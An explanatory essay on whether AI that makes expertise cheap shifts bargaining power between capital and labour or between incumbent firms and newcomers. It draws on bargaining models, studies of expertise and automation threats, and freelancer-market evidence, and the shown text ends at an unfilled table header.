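# Does AI that makes expertise cheap shift bargaining power between capital and labour, or between incumbents and newcomers?

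## What is being argued, and what gives a party bargaining power?

Expertise is knowledge or skill that a task requires and few people have. Its scarcity has long supported high pay in fields such as law, finance and software, because employers could not easily replace the skilled people they lost. AI systems now do much of this work cheaply, including coding, copywriting, legal research and data analysis. Economists call a skill commoditised when many interchangeable sources offer it at a price near its cost.

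Some people expect small newcomers to gain at the expense of both highly paid professionals and people who already have money. Others expect owners, established firms and AI suppliers to keep most of the benefit. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how income divides between capital and labour with whether incumbents or newcomers come out ahead. Capital here means productive assets other than human labour, such as data centres and software, and not the money that can buy them.

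### The two arguments

The optimistic argument is a chain of six claims.

1. AI makes skilled work cheap.
2. Firms need fewer skilled employees for the same output, so payrolls fall.
3. Skilled workers lose leverage, because an employer can more easily do without any one of them.
4. Payroll is a large part of a young firm's spending, so a founder needs less money to start.
5. Founders who need less money can turn investors down, so existing wealth loses leverage.
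6. Small newcomers can therefore compete with established firms.

The argument is optimistic from the newcomer's position. For a well-paid employee, half of it is bad news.

Parts of the chain have prominent defenders. Microsoft has published a remark by Karim Lakhani, a professor at Harvard Business School, that generative AI "is lowering the cost of expertise". Lakhani and three Microsoft strategists developed the idea in a 2025 article for *Harvard Business Review*. The article argues that cheaper expertise lowers the barriers for new entrants, according to a summary in *Thriving in the AI Era*, from the D^3 Institute at Harvard. Its example is a small online retailer that competes with bigger firms by buying in its website, advertising, payments and logistics. Three of the four writers work for Microsoft, which sells AI and so has a stake in the claim. The example also reflects decades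 of outsourcing more than it does AI, and the retailer depends on several outside suppliers.

The opposing argument accepts that skilled work is getting cheaper.

1. Owners and established firms can use the same AI, so their costs fall too.
2. Once many firms can do the expert work, success depends on whatever else is scarce. Economists call these things complementary assets: distribution, data, licences, customers' trust.
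3. Established firms and AI suppliers already hold many of these assets, and people with money can buy others.
4. The holders have good reason to keep the gains as profit unless a competitor, a worker or a law forces them to share.
5. Owners and incumbents therefore keep most of what cheap expertise saves.

Peter Walker of Carta, a company that manages share ownership for startups, told Fortune (2025) that AI should make products easier to build and copy. Many companies would then offer the same thing, and each would need money for marketing to stand out. A founder quoted in another Fortune article (2025) said, "Production costs are crashing while distribution stays just as hard to crack." These are impressions from people in the trade, not measurements, but they suggest where the optimistic argument could fail. A founder may need less money to build a product but at least as much as before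 to get anyone to notice it. In that case, investors keep their leverage even though the price of skilled work has collapsed.

The sociologist Gerbrand Tholen (2026), in *From human capital to asset ownership*, makes the opposing case more carefully by separating two mechanisms. The first is substitutability. An employer who can get a worker's skill as a cheap tool needs that worker less, whoever supplies the tool. Competition among AI models weakens the worker's position further by making the tool cheaper. The second is enclosure. A few companies own the cloud platforms, proprietary models and hardware that the tools depend on, and they can charge for access.

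The two sides mostly agree about skilled workers, whose position weakens in both accounts. They disagree about whether newcomers can get the inputs that stay scarce.

### Two contests

The contest between capital and labour is over how income is divided between people who own productive assets and people who are paid for work. A common measure is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that this share has fallen markedly in the United States since the 1980s, and that much of the gain from the present AI investment boom is not reaching workers. The long decline is by itself little evidence about the effects of cheap expertise, but it does mean that labour's share was already falling when AI arrived.

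Incumbents and newcomers compete over who holds a position in a market. A newcomer can displace an incumbent without changing the labour share, and the labour share can fall while the same firms lead every industry. Either capital or labour can gain, whether incumbents or newcomers win.

| | Incumbents gain | Newcomers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gains | Established firms cut skilled staff, hold their prices and keep the savings as profit. | New firms with hardly any employees take customers from older ones. The income goes mostly to their owners and to AI suppliers. |
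| Labour gains | Established firms keep their customers, but AI makes their experienced staff more valuable and no easier to replace, so pay rises faster than profit. | Many small firms enter, compete profits away and bid against one another for staff, so more of the income goes to pay. |

The optimistic argument is hard to place in this table because it predicts that newcomers gain while both employees and investors lose leverage, and it leaves open where the income goes. A person who runs a firm alone with AI tools is also hard to place, because their earnings are partly pay for work and partly a return on ownership. The opposing argument fits the top left cell, although capital could gain without incumbents gaining if new AI companies took the profits of old firms. The table also assumes that human work still earns a substantial income, which would not hold if AI replaced most labour.

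Workers can also be incumbents, who already have a place in an occupation, or newcomers, who are trying to get in. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, describe how scanners and stock systems took over inventory clerks' tracking and pricing calculations. More people could then do the job, which gave them an opportunity but put pressure on existing clerks' pay.

Generative AI can weaken established professionals against both employers and newcomers. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) distinguishes these two pressures on the city's most educated workers. AI can substitute for their skills, which weakens their position with employers, and it can let less skilled people into their line of work, which increases competition. Employers gain from the substitution, while some of the gain from the added competition goes to other workers.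 Because both pressures lower professionals' wages, wages alone cannot show whether professionals are losing to employers or to newcomers.

### Who can claim the saving

When AI makes a piece of work cheaper, the workers, the owners of the firm that uses the AI, its customers and the AI suppliers can each claim part of the saving. For example, if a design firm's labour cost for a brochure falls from $1,000 to $400 and the AI supplier charges $100, the remaining $500 can become profit for the owners, higher pay for the designers who stay, or a lower price for the client.

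Competition largely determines who gets the $500. If several firms can produce the same brochure, each has a reason to undercut the others, and the client ends up with most of the money. If the firm can switch between AI models at little cost, the supplier cannot charge much more than $100. The designers' share depends on whether the firm still needs them. ProMarket, a publication on competition economics, treats this as the deciding question for workers. It argues that employment and wages can rise where AI pays off only in combination with human work, but that elsewhere workers' share of output may shrink even as output grows.

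Customers are not a party to either contest, but they can receive most of the gains. For example, a newcomer can drive out an incumbent by cutting prices so far that owners as a group earn less than before.

### Outside options and rent

A party's bargaining power depends heavily on its outside option, which is what it would get if the deal fell through. A worker's outside option may be another job or unemployment benefit, while an employer's may be another applicant, a contractor or an AI system.

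An outside option matters even if nobody ever uses it. CORE Econ's *Changing the rules*, part of an economics textbook, shows this with a polluting firm called Bunker and a worker who can leave town. The worker's quality of life elsewhere is 50, so Bunker limits its pollution just enough to leave the worker with 51 and keeps a profit of 169. If quality of life elsewhere rises to 80, Bunker has to leave the worker with 81. The worker gains 30 without leaving, and Bunker's profit falls to 139.

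CORE Econ's *Glossary* defines a party's economic rent as the difference between what it gets and what it would get from its next best alternative. Bunker's worker has a rent of 1 in both cases, but is much better off in the second. A party can therefore have a small rent and a good income if its alternatives are also good.

Employers sometimes choose to pay workers a rent. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a firm that cannot write careful effort into a contract, so it may pay more than the worker's outside option to make that effort worthwhile. Other rents come from owning something scarce. Tholen uses "rent" in this second sense for AI infrastructure, and some writers in the Marxian tradition object that the word then covers almost any profit. Maher and Aquanno would count only returns that stay above the social average as rent, and they argue that even leading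 technology firms fall short of that. Tholen replies that the argument concerns how the income arises and does not depend on unusually high profits. That is a fair defence of the definition, but anyone who claims that AI suppliers are taking an outsized share of the gains does need the profit figures.

### The bargaining formula

A short formula ties these ideas together. Let *y* be the value of what a worker produces in a year, *o* the worker's outside option, and *d* the employer's payoff without the worker. At a wage *w*, the worker gains *w* − *o* from taking the job, and the employer gains *y* − *w* − *d* from filling it. Add the two and the wage drops out, leaving *y* − *o* − *d*. This is the surplus, the amount the deal creates beyond what the parties could get separately. If *b* is the worker's share of it, between 0 and 1, then

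w = o + b(y − o − d)

In an invented baseline case, the worker produces $200,000 and could earn $100,000 elsewhere. The employer gets nothing if the worker leaves, so *d* = 0. The surplus is therefore $100,000. With *b* = 0.5, each side gets half of it, and the wage is $150,000.

Leduc and Liu (2020), in *Robots or Workers?*, use the same rule in a larger model of the US economy, where the employer's fallback includes the chance to automate an unfilled job. They set the worker's share at 0.5, which is a convention from earlier research rather than a measurement. *b* reflects a mixture of rules, patience and organisation. Unions are one example, and CORE Econ's *Sharing the economic benefits* cites evidence that wages in US households with union members were 10–20% higher than in other households.

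Bargaining power in the ordinary sense covers more than *b*. A worker whose alternatives get worse, or whose employer finds a better fallback, has less bargaining power even if worker and employer still split the surplus evenly. The next table changes one number at a time, for reasons unrelated to AI, which may change several at once. Each change brings the wage to $130,000.

| What changes | Wage | Employer's payoff | Wage as a share of output |
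|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $150,000 | $50,000 | 75% |
| Customers pay less for the work: *y* falls to $160,000 | $130,000 | $30,000 | 81% |
| A rival employer closes: *o* falls to $60,000 | $130,000 | $70,000 | 65% |
| The employer finds a contractor: *d* rises to $40,000 | $130,000 | $70,000 | 65% |
| Workers lose their union: *b* falls to 0.3 | $130,000 | $70,000 | 65% |

The worker loses $20,000 in every case. If demand for the work falls or the worker becomes less productive, the employer also loses $20,000. If the worker's bargaining power falls, the employer gains the $20,000. A pay cut is therefore poor evidence of a shift from labour to capital without information about output or profit.

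Employment is another clue. If *y* drops below $100,000 in the baseline, no surplus is left and the employer does not fill the post. A lower *b* or *o* never has that effect. Widespread job losses would suggest weak demand, or an employer's fallback so good that it no longer needs the worker, while lower pay with steady employment looks more like lost bargaining power. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, add a further test: whether workers' decisions to leave respond less to pay than they used to. If so, employers have gained monopsony power, the ability to pay less than a worker contributes because the worker cannot easily go elsewhere.

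The formula describes one worker and one employer, so it leaves out harms that pass between firms. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), one firm's automation hurts other firms through the market for their products, and no agreement between a firm and its own staff can fix that. Wages may also follow a different rule. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a worker earns the highest bid any firm makes and the outside option only sets a minimum, so a modest change in that option may not affect pay.

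Demand and bargaining power are also harder to separate in a real labour market than in the table. If other employers stop hiring accountants, an accountant has fewer jobs to move to, which lowers *o* even if the accountant's own output is as valuable as before.

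## When AI can do expert tasks, which workers gain and which lose?

A worker's bargaining power depends partly on how many other people could do the same job. AI can increase that number by taking over the hard parts of the job, or reduce it by taking over the easy parts.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares inventory clerks with accounting clerks. Computers took over the inventory clerks' pricing calculations and the accounting clerks' routine work, such as recording transactions and reconciling bank statements. Accounting clerks were left mostly with problem-solving that takes training, so their job became harder to qualify for. The inventory job became easier to qualify for, because the remaining work was mostly counting, weighing and shelving.

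| US workers | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Average real pay across all occupations rose by roughly a quarter over the same years, so accounting clerks did somewhat better than most workers and inventory clerks did much worse. A measure of exposure to automation would not have shown this difference, because computers could do much of the work in both jobs.

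The model behind the comparison has two main assumptions. The first is that a worker can do any task at or below their own level of expertise and none above it. The second is that each worker must do every task in the job that a machine cannot. A worker therefore qualifies for a job only if they can do its hardest remaining task.

Let *e* be a worker's expertise, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose machines can do every expert task up to level *I*. The worker can then hold any job whose hardest task is at or below the larger of *e* and *I*. If *I* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a job whose hardest task is at 0.6 no longer requires training, because someone with expertise of 0.2 can do the tasks that machines can't. A job whose hardest task is at 0.9 still needs an expert at that level, who now spends less time on simple work and gets more done.

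Pay falls in the first job as people enter, although the entrants earn more than before. In the second job, pay rises but employment shrinks relative to the jobs that have opened up. In the model, each advance in automation raises total output but makes at least some workers worse off.

### Forty years of evidence

No official dataset records how much expertise a task takes, so Autor and Thompson infer it from the wording of task descriptions. Specialists coin words for things they discuss often, and outsiders rarely see those words. A word counts as expert if it is rare in ordinary reading and appears mostly in one subject. "Elasticity" counts because it appears mostly in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it is not counted as expert because it appears in law, medicine and literature alike. A task's score is the average for its words, and an occupation's score is the average for its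 tasks.

This measure is crude. The raw scores make "mop" look like a specialist's word, so Autor and Thompson try to correct them with a list of words that young schoolchildren know. Managers score too low because their task descriptions are vague. Still, occupations with higher scores pay more, even after accounting for workers' education.

Autor and Thompson measured how jobs changed by matching tasks by meaning between a 1977 government dictionary of occupations and its 2018 successor. They counted a task as removed if it had no close match in the later list, and as added if it had none in the earlier one. They then compared these changes with pay and employment in 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018.

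When the expertise required for an occupation's tasks rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18% relative to other occupations. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations went with a 5.1% fall in employment. A 10% increase in the number of tasks went with about 3.3% higher pay and 14% more jobs. Pay and employment therefore moved together when an occupation gained or lost tasks, but in opposite directions when changes in expertise made it harder or easier to enter. If an occupation's pay falls while its employment rises, easier entry is a more likely cause than weak demand.

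These are correlations, and something else could have changed both the tasks and the pay. Autor and Thompson therefore looked at routine tasks, which made up about two-thirds of those removed. They calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if all its routine tasks from 1977 had vanished, and used the result to predict changes in wages and employment. Wages changed as predicted, but the match for employment was clear only after they excluded four occupations in which the number of jobs had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators and two kinds of factory machine operator.

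Autor and Thompson leave them out because their model assumes every job keeps some tasks that no machine can do. With AI, that is the model's most doubtful assumption. An occupation that loses only its expert tasks may open up to more people, as inventory work did, but one that loses nearly all its tasks is more likely to mostly disappear, as telephone operating did.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the fall in accounting clerks' employment. Computers made each clerk more productive, and firms may have needed only a limited amount of bookkeeping. Employment would then have fallen because firms needed fewer clerks, not because too few people qualified.

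### Taxi driving

The expert task in driving a London black cab is finding the route, and drivers spend years memorising the city's streets for a test known as the Knowledge. Satellite navigation now gives anyone with a phone a usable route. In the expertise model's terms, it automated the hardest task in the job and left driving, which most adults can do. The model predicts more drivers and lower pay for the established ones.

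Ride-hailing companies such as Uber built a business on drivers who had never learned the streets. These new drivers gained a flexible way to earn money, and passengers gained more cars to choose from and often a lower fare. Established drivers lost some of the protection their training had given them. The companies were able to take a commission on each trip because access to a large pool of passengers stayed scarce while finding a route became easy.

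Ride-hailing newcomers hurt some established owners as well as established workers. New York limits the number of yellow cabs by requiring each one to have a medallion, a permit that people can own and rent out. Medallions lost most of their value after ride-hailing arrived, although risky lending had inflated the price beforehand.

The case is a better illustration than a test, because Uber also got round limits on the number of cabs, matched drivers with passengers by phone and adjusted fares to demand. If a cab driver's earnings fell after Uber arrived, navigation was only one possible reason.

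### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

In the taxi case, the machine gave directions and a person still drove. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models how the effects differ when an AI system can do the whole job.

They start from an economy without AI in which people differ in knowledge, again on a scale from 0 to 1. A person can solve a problem if their knowledge exceeds its difficulty, and otherwise has to ask someone who knows more. Firms therefore give routine work to less knowledgeable people and keep the most knowledgeable for problems the others cannot solve. If workers can handle 80% of their problems and each request for help takes half a unit of an expert's time, one expert can support 10 workers. Experts earn a lot because they can apply their knowledge to many people's problems.

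In the model, AI comes in any number of identical copies with a fixed level of knowledge. Autonomous AI can do routine work and give advice, while assist-only AI can only give advice. The table applies the model's wage equations to one of the paper's examples, in which knowledge is spread evenly across the population and help takes half a unit of time. An income of 1 equals the output of a person who can solve every problem alone. "Basic" AI has a knowledge level of 0.425, and "advanced" AI has 0.85.

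| | Income of the least knowledgeable person | Income of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Basic AI, assist-only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced AI, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI, assist-only | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Basic autonomous AI hurts the least knowledgeable workers. It competes with them for routine work, and it draws the best experts away to supervise AI, so the people these workers can ask for help are less knowledgeable. Advanced autonomous AI leaves them slightly better off overall because it is good enough to advise them itself.

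They gain far more from advanced AI that can only assist than from the autonomous version, because the computing power is cheaper. A copy of the autonomous version could produce 0.85 working alone, so anyone who wants its advice has to pay for that lost output. Assist-only AI has no other use, so when computing power is plentiful, its price falls to zero and the worker keeps the whole benefit.

The order is reversed for the most knowledgeable person. Autonomous AI gives this expert cheap staff. The expert can supervise about 13 copies of the advanced version, raise each copy's output from 0.85 to 1, and keep the difference. Assist-only AI does no routine work for the expert and competes with the expert's advice.

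People who know about as much as autonomous AI are the most certain to lose from it. In the advanced case, the earnings of someone with a knowledge level of 0.85 fall from 1.00 to 0.85, the price of a copy of the AI. Many of the skilled professionals in the optimistic argument are probably in this position, because they are well above the bottom of their field but below the very top.

In the model, owners of computing power earn nothing from assist-only AI and a good deal from autonomous AI. Total output is higher with autonomous AI than with assist-only AI, though, and total labour income is still higher than with no AI. A rule that limited AI to giving advice would reduce inequality but also reduce output.

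These results depend on AI remaining less capable than the best human experts. If it matches them, the most knowledgeable people lose too. And if computing power grows until it exceeds the work available, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

Ide and Talamàs use their distinction to explain why the evidence seemed contradictory. Several experiments found that AI assistants help the least skilled workers most, while early data on job adverts suggested that firms wanted fewer junior office workers and more executives. The experiments tested AI as an adviser, but firms may have been hiring as though it were a junior colleague. This explanation is plausible, although job adverts can change for many other reasons. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) adds that AI makes mistakes, so someone has to check its work and pass on the difficult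 cases. This extra work changes the predictions about whom firms will need.

### Competence and coordination

Ide and Talamàs rank everyone on one scale, whereas *Organizing Intelligence*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, separates skill at particular tasks (competence) from the ability to work well with others (coordination).

Its worked example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, writers score the reverse, and coordinators score only 1 at both. A firm needs both skills, and weakness in either lowers its overall competence, so a coder working alone scores 1.8 overall, while a balanced team of coders and writers scores 5. A team of people can therefore outperform an AI that beats each of them individually.

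Coordination determines how large a firm should be. Output per person rises as a firm grows, because people can divide the work, and then falls as they spend more time keeping one another informed. With an average coordination score of 0.75, the best size is 6 people. At 0.95 it would be 34, and above 1 a firm would always gain from growing.

Without AI, the coders and writers each earn 4.15 and the coordinators earn 2.41, in units where running one copy of an AI costs 1. If AI reaches average human ability, those wages fall to 2.90 and 1.30, although everyone keeps their job. If AI then surpasses every human at coding and writing but gets no better at coordinating, the coordinators earn more than the coders and writers, 0.48 against 0.39, because the ability to organise very capable AI has become scarce.

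If AI instead becomes excellent at coordinating but its task skills stay modest, all the specialists keep their jobs and some coordinators lose theirs. A single giant AI firm takes over the larger of the example's two markets, while firms that employ people survive in the smaller one.

Whether AI improves at tasks or at coordination therefore matters for newcomers as well as for workers. Better task skills make production cheaper without making large firms more efficient than small ones, which leaves room for small competitors, whereas better coordination removes the disadvantages of being large.

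The figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and even the coordinators who overtake the specialists earn far less than they did before AI. The paper describes current AI as fairly poor at coordinating, citing 2025 tests in which groups of language models failed on 41–87% of tasks. If that is still roughly right, experienced managers are in a stronger position than specialists for now, but AI has been improving quickly, so last year's test results are a poor basis for planning a career.

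### What clients of freelancers look for

Online freelancing is a good place to look for early effects of AI, because clients hire for short jobs and can see a price beside each profile. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied 49,610 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They asked whether clients now give more weight to price and less to signs of skill.

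For each quarter, Siddiq and Zhang used four kinds of information to predict how many contracts a freelancer would win: the freelancer's self-description, credentials, reputation on the platform and hourly rate. They ran the prediction with every combination of the four and averaged how much each kind changed the result. They then compared how these averages changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in lines of work with high and low AI exposure. Translation was among the most exposed and audio production among the least.

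In the most exposed work, the combined weight of the three skill signals fell by 7.8% relative to unexposed work, while the weight of price rose by 1.1%. In the last four quarters of the study, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

The weights on the skill signals fell partly because the four weights have to add up to predicted demand, and demand in the most exposed work fell by about 7%. It matters more that the weight on price rose while the other three fell, but the rise was small, and the weight on price had already been shifting slightly before ChatGPT.

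Price could also matter more because clients had started to treat a high rate as a sign of quality, so Siddiq and Zhang checked who won the contracts. Freelancers with strong skill signals had always won more work, and their lead shrank by an extra 6.2% in the most exposed categories. The evidence that contracts also moved towards cheaper freelancers is clear only in the last four quarters, when the extra shift was 7.9%. Over the whole period it was 3.2%, which could be chance.

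Together, the results suggest that clients have started to see freelancers as more interchangeable, but they do not show that anyone's pay fell. Siddiq and Zhang had hourly rates only from March 2026, so they could not tell which freelancers had cut them.

The study also provides little evidence about newcomers, because it includes only people who had won a contract in 2022. Within that group, cheaper freelancers gained on more expensive ones. Other work suggests that competition from outside the group has grown too. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, reports a marked increase in freelancers bidding for software and data work, especially from abroad. The researcher Manav Raj reads this as a sign that AI is making up for gaps in skill. Some fields also had less work to bid for. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that adverts for writing and coding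 jobs fell by 21% relative to those for more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release.

Evidence from freelancing may also overstate how much AI will affect employees. A client who wants one document translated can easily switch to someone cheaper next time, but an employer who replaces an experienced member of staff loses someone who knows the firm.

### Wider access and lower pay

David Autor, the economist behind the expertise model, hopes that AI will let many more people do work now reserved for highly trained professionals, including making some medical and legal decisions. Earlier software followed fixed rules, but Autor writes that AI can "make — or support — one-off, high-stakes decisions" (quoted in Ide and Talamàs). Someone with moderate training and a good AI system might then handle cases that once needed a specialist.

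In Autor's own model, a job will probably pay less if more people can do it. Newcomers can still gain, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 professionals earn $150,000 each, and AI allows another 50 people, who now earn $50,000 each, to join them. If pay in the profession settles at $100,000, the newcomers double their income and the established professionals lose a third of theirs. The combined income of all 150 falls from $17.5 million to $15 million, so labour as a group loses $2.5 million.

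If pay settles at $120,000 instead, the group earns $18 million and labour as a whole gains. The outcome depends largely on how much more of the service people buy when it gets cheaper. Many people go without legal advice because of the cost, so demand for it might grow a lot. Demand for tax preparation probably would not, since most people need only one return a year. Autor and Thompson assume that demand responds strongly in every occupation, which makes a gain for labour more likely in their analysis.

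Average pay can also fall without anyone taking a pay cut, because newcomers are less experienced and earn less. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from pay cuts for people already in the job. They think both happened, but their estimates were too imprecise to show how much each contributed.

The hope also depends on the AI being unable to do the work without a person. A nurse who can make a diagnosis with the help of AI has a more valuable job only if the clinic cannot use the AI without the nurse. If it can, the nurse has to compete with the AI for diagnostic work.

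## How can AI lower a worker's pay without replacing the worker?

An employer that could give part of a job to AI has a better fallback in pay negotiations. It can use that fallback to hold pay down without ever buying the AI, so the worker does the same job for less.

### Four changes to one wage

The same invented worker produces $200,000 a year, could earn $100,000 elsewhere and splits the surplus evenly with the employer. An even split always puts the wage halfway between what the worker could earn elsewhere (*o*) and what the employer would lose without the worker (*y* − *d*). In the baseline the employer has no fallback, so the wage is $150,000, halfway between $100,000 and $200,000.

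| What AI changes | Worker could earn elsewhere | Employer would lose without the worker | Wage | Employer's payoff | Wage as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $100,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | 75% |
| Employer gains a fallback worth $60,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 | 60% |
| Same fallback, and the worker's outside option drops to $80,000 | $80,000 | $140,000 | $110,000 | $90,000 | 55% |
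| Same fallback, and the worker's output rises to $260,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 | $110,000 | 58% |
| Same fallback, and the worker could earn $120,000 by setting up alone | $120,000 | $140,000 | $130,000 | $70,000 | 65% |

With a $60,000 fallback, the employer still prefers to keep the worker, who brings in $80,000 after wages. The AI stays unused, but the worker loses $30,000 a year. The employer would drop the worker only if the fallback were worth more than $100,000, and by then the wage would already have fallen as far as it will go, to $100,000.

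The worker's outside option may also get worse, because other employers can use the same AI and may need fewer people. That would cost the worker another $10,000.

If AI also makes the worker more productive, the two effects on the wage can cancel out. Here output and the employer's fallback both rise by $60,000, so the wage returns to $150,000. But the employer's payoff more than doubles, and the worker's share of output falls from 75% to about 58%.

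Pay can even rise while labour's share of income falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that a competitive economy has some labour share at which wages are highest. They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries have labour shares above that level, so more automation should raise wages there. They attribute 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. But they assume competitive markets, which leaves out the bargaining problem in the table.

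The example of the worker who could set up alone links bargaining between capital and labour to competition between incumbents and newcomers. If AI makes it cheap to start a business, an employee can threaten to become a newcomer, and in this example that threat is worth $10,000 a year even to an employee who never leaves. The threat works only if the employee could really find customers alone. If working alone paid more than $140,000, no wage would suit both sides and the worker would leave.

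### How the threat of automation works

Leduc and Liu built the employer's fallback into a model of the US labour market. It works in four steps:

1. Each quarter, a firm with an unfilled job learns how much it would cost to install a robot to do it. If the cost is low enough, the firm buys the robot. Otherwise it advertises the job.
2. If the firm finds a worker, the two bargain over the wage.
3. If it finds nobody, the job stays open, and the firm may be able to automate it the next quarter.
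4. This possibility makes an open job more valuable to the firm, so the firm has less to lose if wage talks fail, and the worker has to accept less.

The possibility of automating a job also makes an unfilled position worth more to firms, which encourages them to create jobs. In the estimated model, the threat of automation therefore lowers both wages and unemployment. This threat is strongest in a boom, when robots are more profitable and a shortage of workers would otherwise push pay up.

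Leduc and Liu based some of the model's numbers on earlier research and US averages. For example, workers get half the surplus, and 10% of jobs end each quarter. They estimated others, including the costs of creating a job and installing a robot, by fitting the model to US data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018.

A comparison of the model with and without automation suggested that automation reduced total real wage growth between 2013 and 2018 by roughly 10% and kept unemployment about 2.5 percentage points lower on average.

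Those figures come from the 2020 version. Leduc and Liu later revised the model and published it as *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024). The argument stayed the same, but at least one estimate shrank a lot. In the 2020 version, removing automation reduced swings in the number of vacancies per unemployed person, relative to swings in wages, by about 76%. In a 2023 draft the reduction was 36%, according to progress.org's summary.

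The model cannot show that employers bargain this way. It treats robots as perfect substitutes for workers. Leduc and Liu also acknowledge that offshoring, weaker unions and less competition between firms could have had similar effects. In *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (San Francisco Fed, 2019), they attributed a substantial part of the long fall in the US labour share to automation. The 2020 paper makes a narrower claim, applying the model only to the share's ups and downs over the business cycle.

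### Evidence from earlier automation

Two tests of the threat use data from before generative AI. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) combined a large US household survey with an index of how easily machines could do each occupation's work. It found that the threat of automation lowered wages even where firms had not adopted the technology, and that experience added less to pay in threatened occupations. However, what machines could do is a rough guide to what employers threaten, and pay in these occupations may have been weak for other reasons.

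*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) measured employers' power over pay in German manufacturing between 1997 and 2018. The average plant paid workers 79 cents of each extra euro they brought in. The study then tested whether the gap between pay and the extra revenue workers brought in widened in districts more exposed to industrial robots. Local conditions could affect both robot use and pay, so the study predicted each district's exposure from robot use in six other European countries.

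Across Germany, robots had no clear effect on the gap between what workers contribute and what they are paid. The gap clearly widened only for workers doing routine tasks in East German districts with low union coverage, where one more robot per 1,000 workers raised the ratio of contribution to pay by 0.05. With that increase, a routine worker at the German average would receive about 75 cents of each extra euro they bring in, instead of 77. In districts with high union coverage, the estimates for routine workers were about a tenth as large and could have been due to chance.

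Byambasuren gives plausible reasons for the difference. East German workers have fewer employers to choose from and are reluctant to move west. Most big carmakers are in the west, so workers in the east may face the threat of car-industry robots more than the robots themselves. But the effect appears in only one of the twelve groups formed by splitting the data by region, union coverage and type of work, so it is weak evidence on its own.

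The two studies also seem to disagree about unions, because Arnoud found a larger effect on wages where unions were stronger. This may be because unionised workers have more to lose. Under the bargaining formula, an employer's $60,000 fallback takes $30,000 from a worker who gets half the surplus and only $18,000 from one who gets 30%. But a strong union can make it harder for an employer to use its fallback, which would fit the German result.

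The threat of replacement can also raise pay by putting people off an occupation. Byambasuren cites research by Cavounidis and colleagues on American drivers of horse-drawn wagons in the early 1900s, when motor trucks were arriving. Young people avoided the trade, and those who joined earned more. Fortune (2024) reports that the researchers found similar age shifts among dressmakers before garment factories spread, and that Cavounidis suspects the same is happening among truck drivers today. This effect is little comfort to an experienced worker whose skills are useful nowhere else.

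Most workers may not have seen generative AI as much of a threat until recently. In the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, the share of US workers worried about losing their job to AI rose from 5% at the end of 2024 to just over 10% a year later.

### When few workers would leave

Many employers do not bargain with each worker. They set a wage and see who stays. Their monopsony power then depends on the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, *e*, which is the percentage by which the workforce would grow if the firm raised pay by 1%. The standard formula is

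wage / contribution = e / (1 + e)

where a worker's contribution is the revenue that one more worker would bring in.

Suppose a firm employs 100 people at $100,000 each and *e* is 4. To attract one more worker, it has to raise pay by 0.25%, or $250. If it pays everyone the same, the existing staff get the raise too, which adds $25,000 and brings the cost of the new worker to about $125,000. The firm stops hiring when an extra worker would bring in no more than that. It therefore pays each worker $100,000 for a contribution of about $125,000, a ratio of 0.80.

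If *e* falls from 4 to 3, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the wage drops to $93,750, even though the worker is as productive as before and the employer may not own any AI.

*Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) pools earlier estimates and corrects for journals' tendency to publish striking results. It suggests that employers can typically pay workers about 12% less than they contribute, which corresponds to an *e* of about 7. Employers have more of this power over women, and over nurses and teachers, who often have few employers to choose from.

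AI could lower *e* by leaving workers with fewer other jobs to move to, and early data suggest that people in occupations exposed to AI are changing jobs less often.

AI can also make it harder for good workers to prove their skill. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) simulates a freelance platform where written applications no longer reveal anything about skill, because AI can write a good one for anybody. Wages fall, but employers hire less able people and are no better off. Able workers lose contracts and can less convincingly threaten to leave their existing clients.

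### Workers who do what AI cannot

AI can also make workers harder to replace. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so doing one task badly spoils the whole product. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and can do them better.

A hypothetical job with two tasks illustrates how much AI's effect depends on whether it can do both. Each task's quality equals the share of the day the worker spends on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. Without AI, the worker spends half the day on each task, so output is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table ignores the cost of AI.

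| Quality of AI's work | Tasks AI can do | Output with the worker | Output without the worker | Employer would lose without the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
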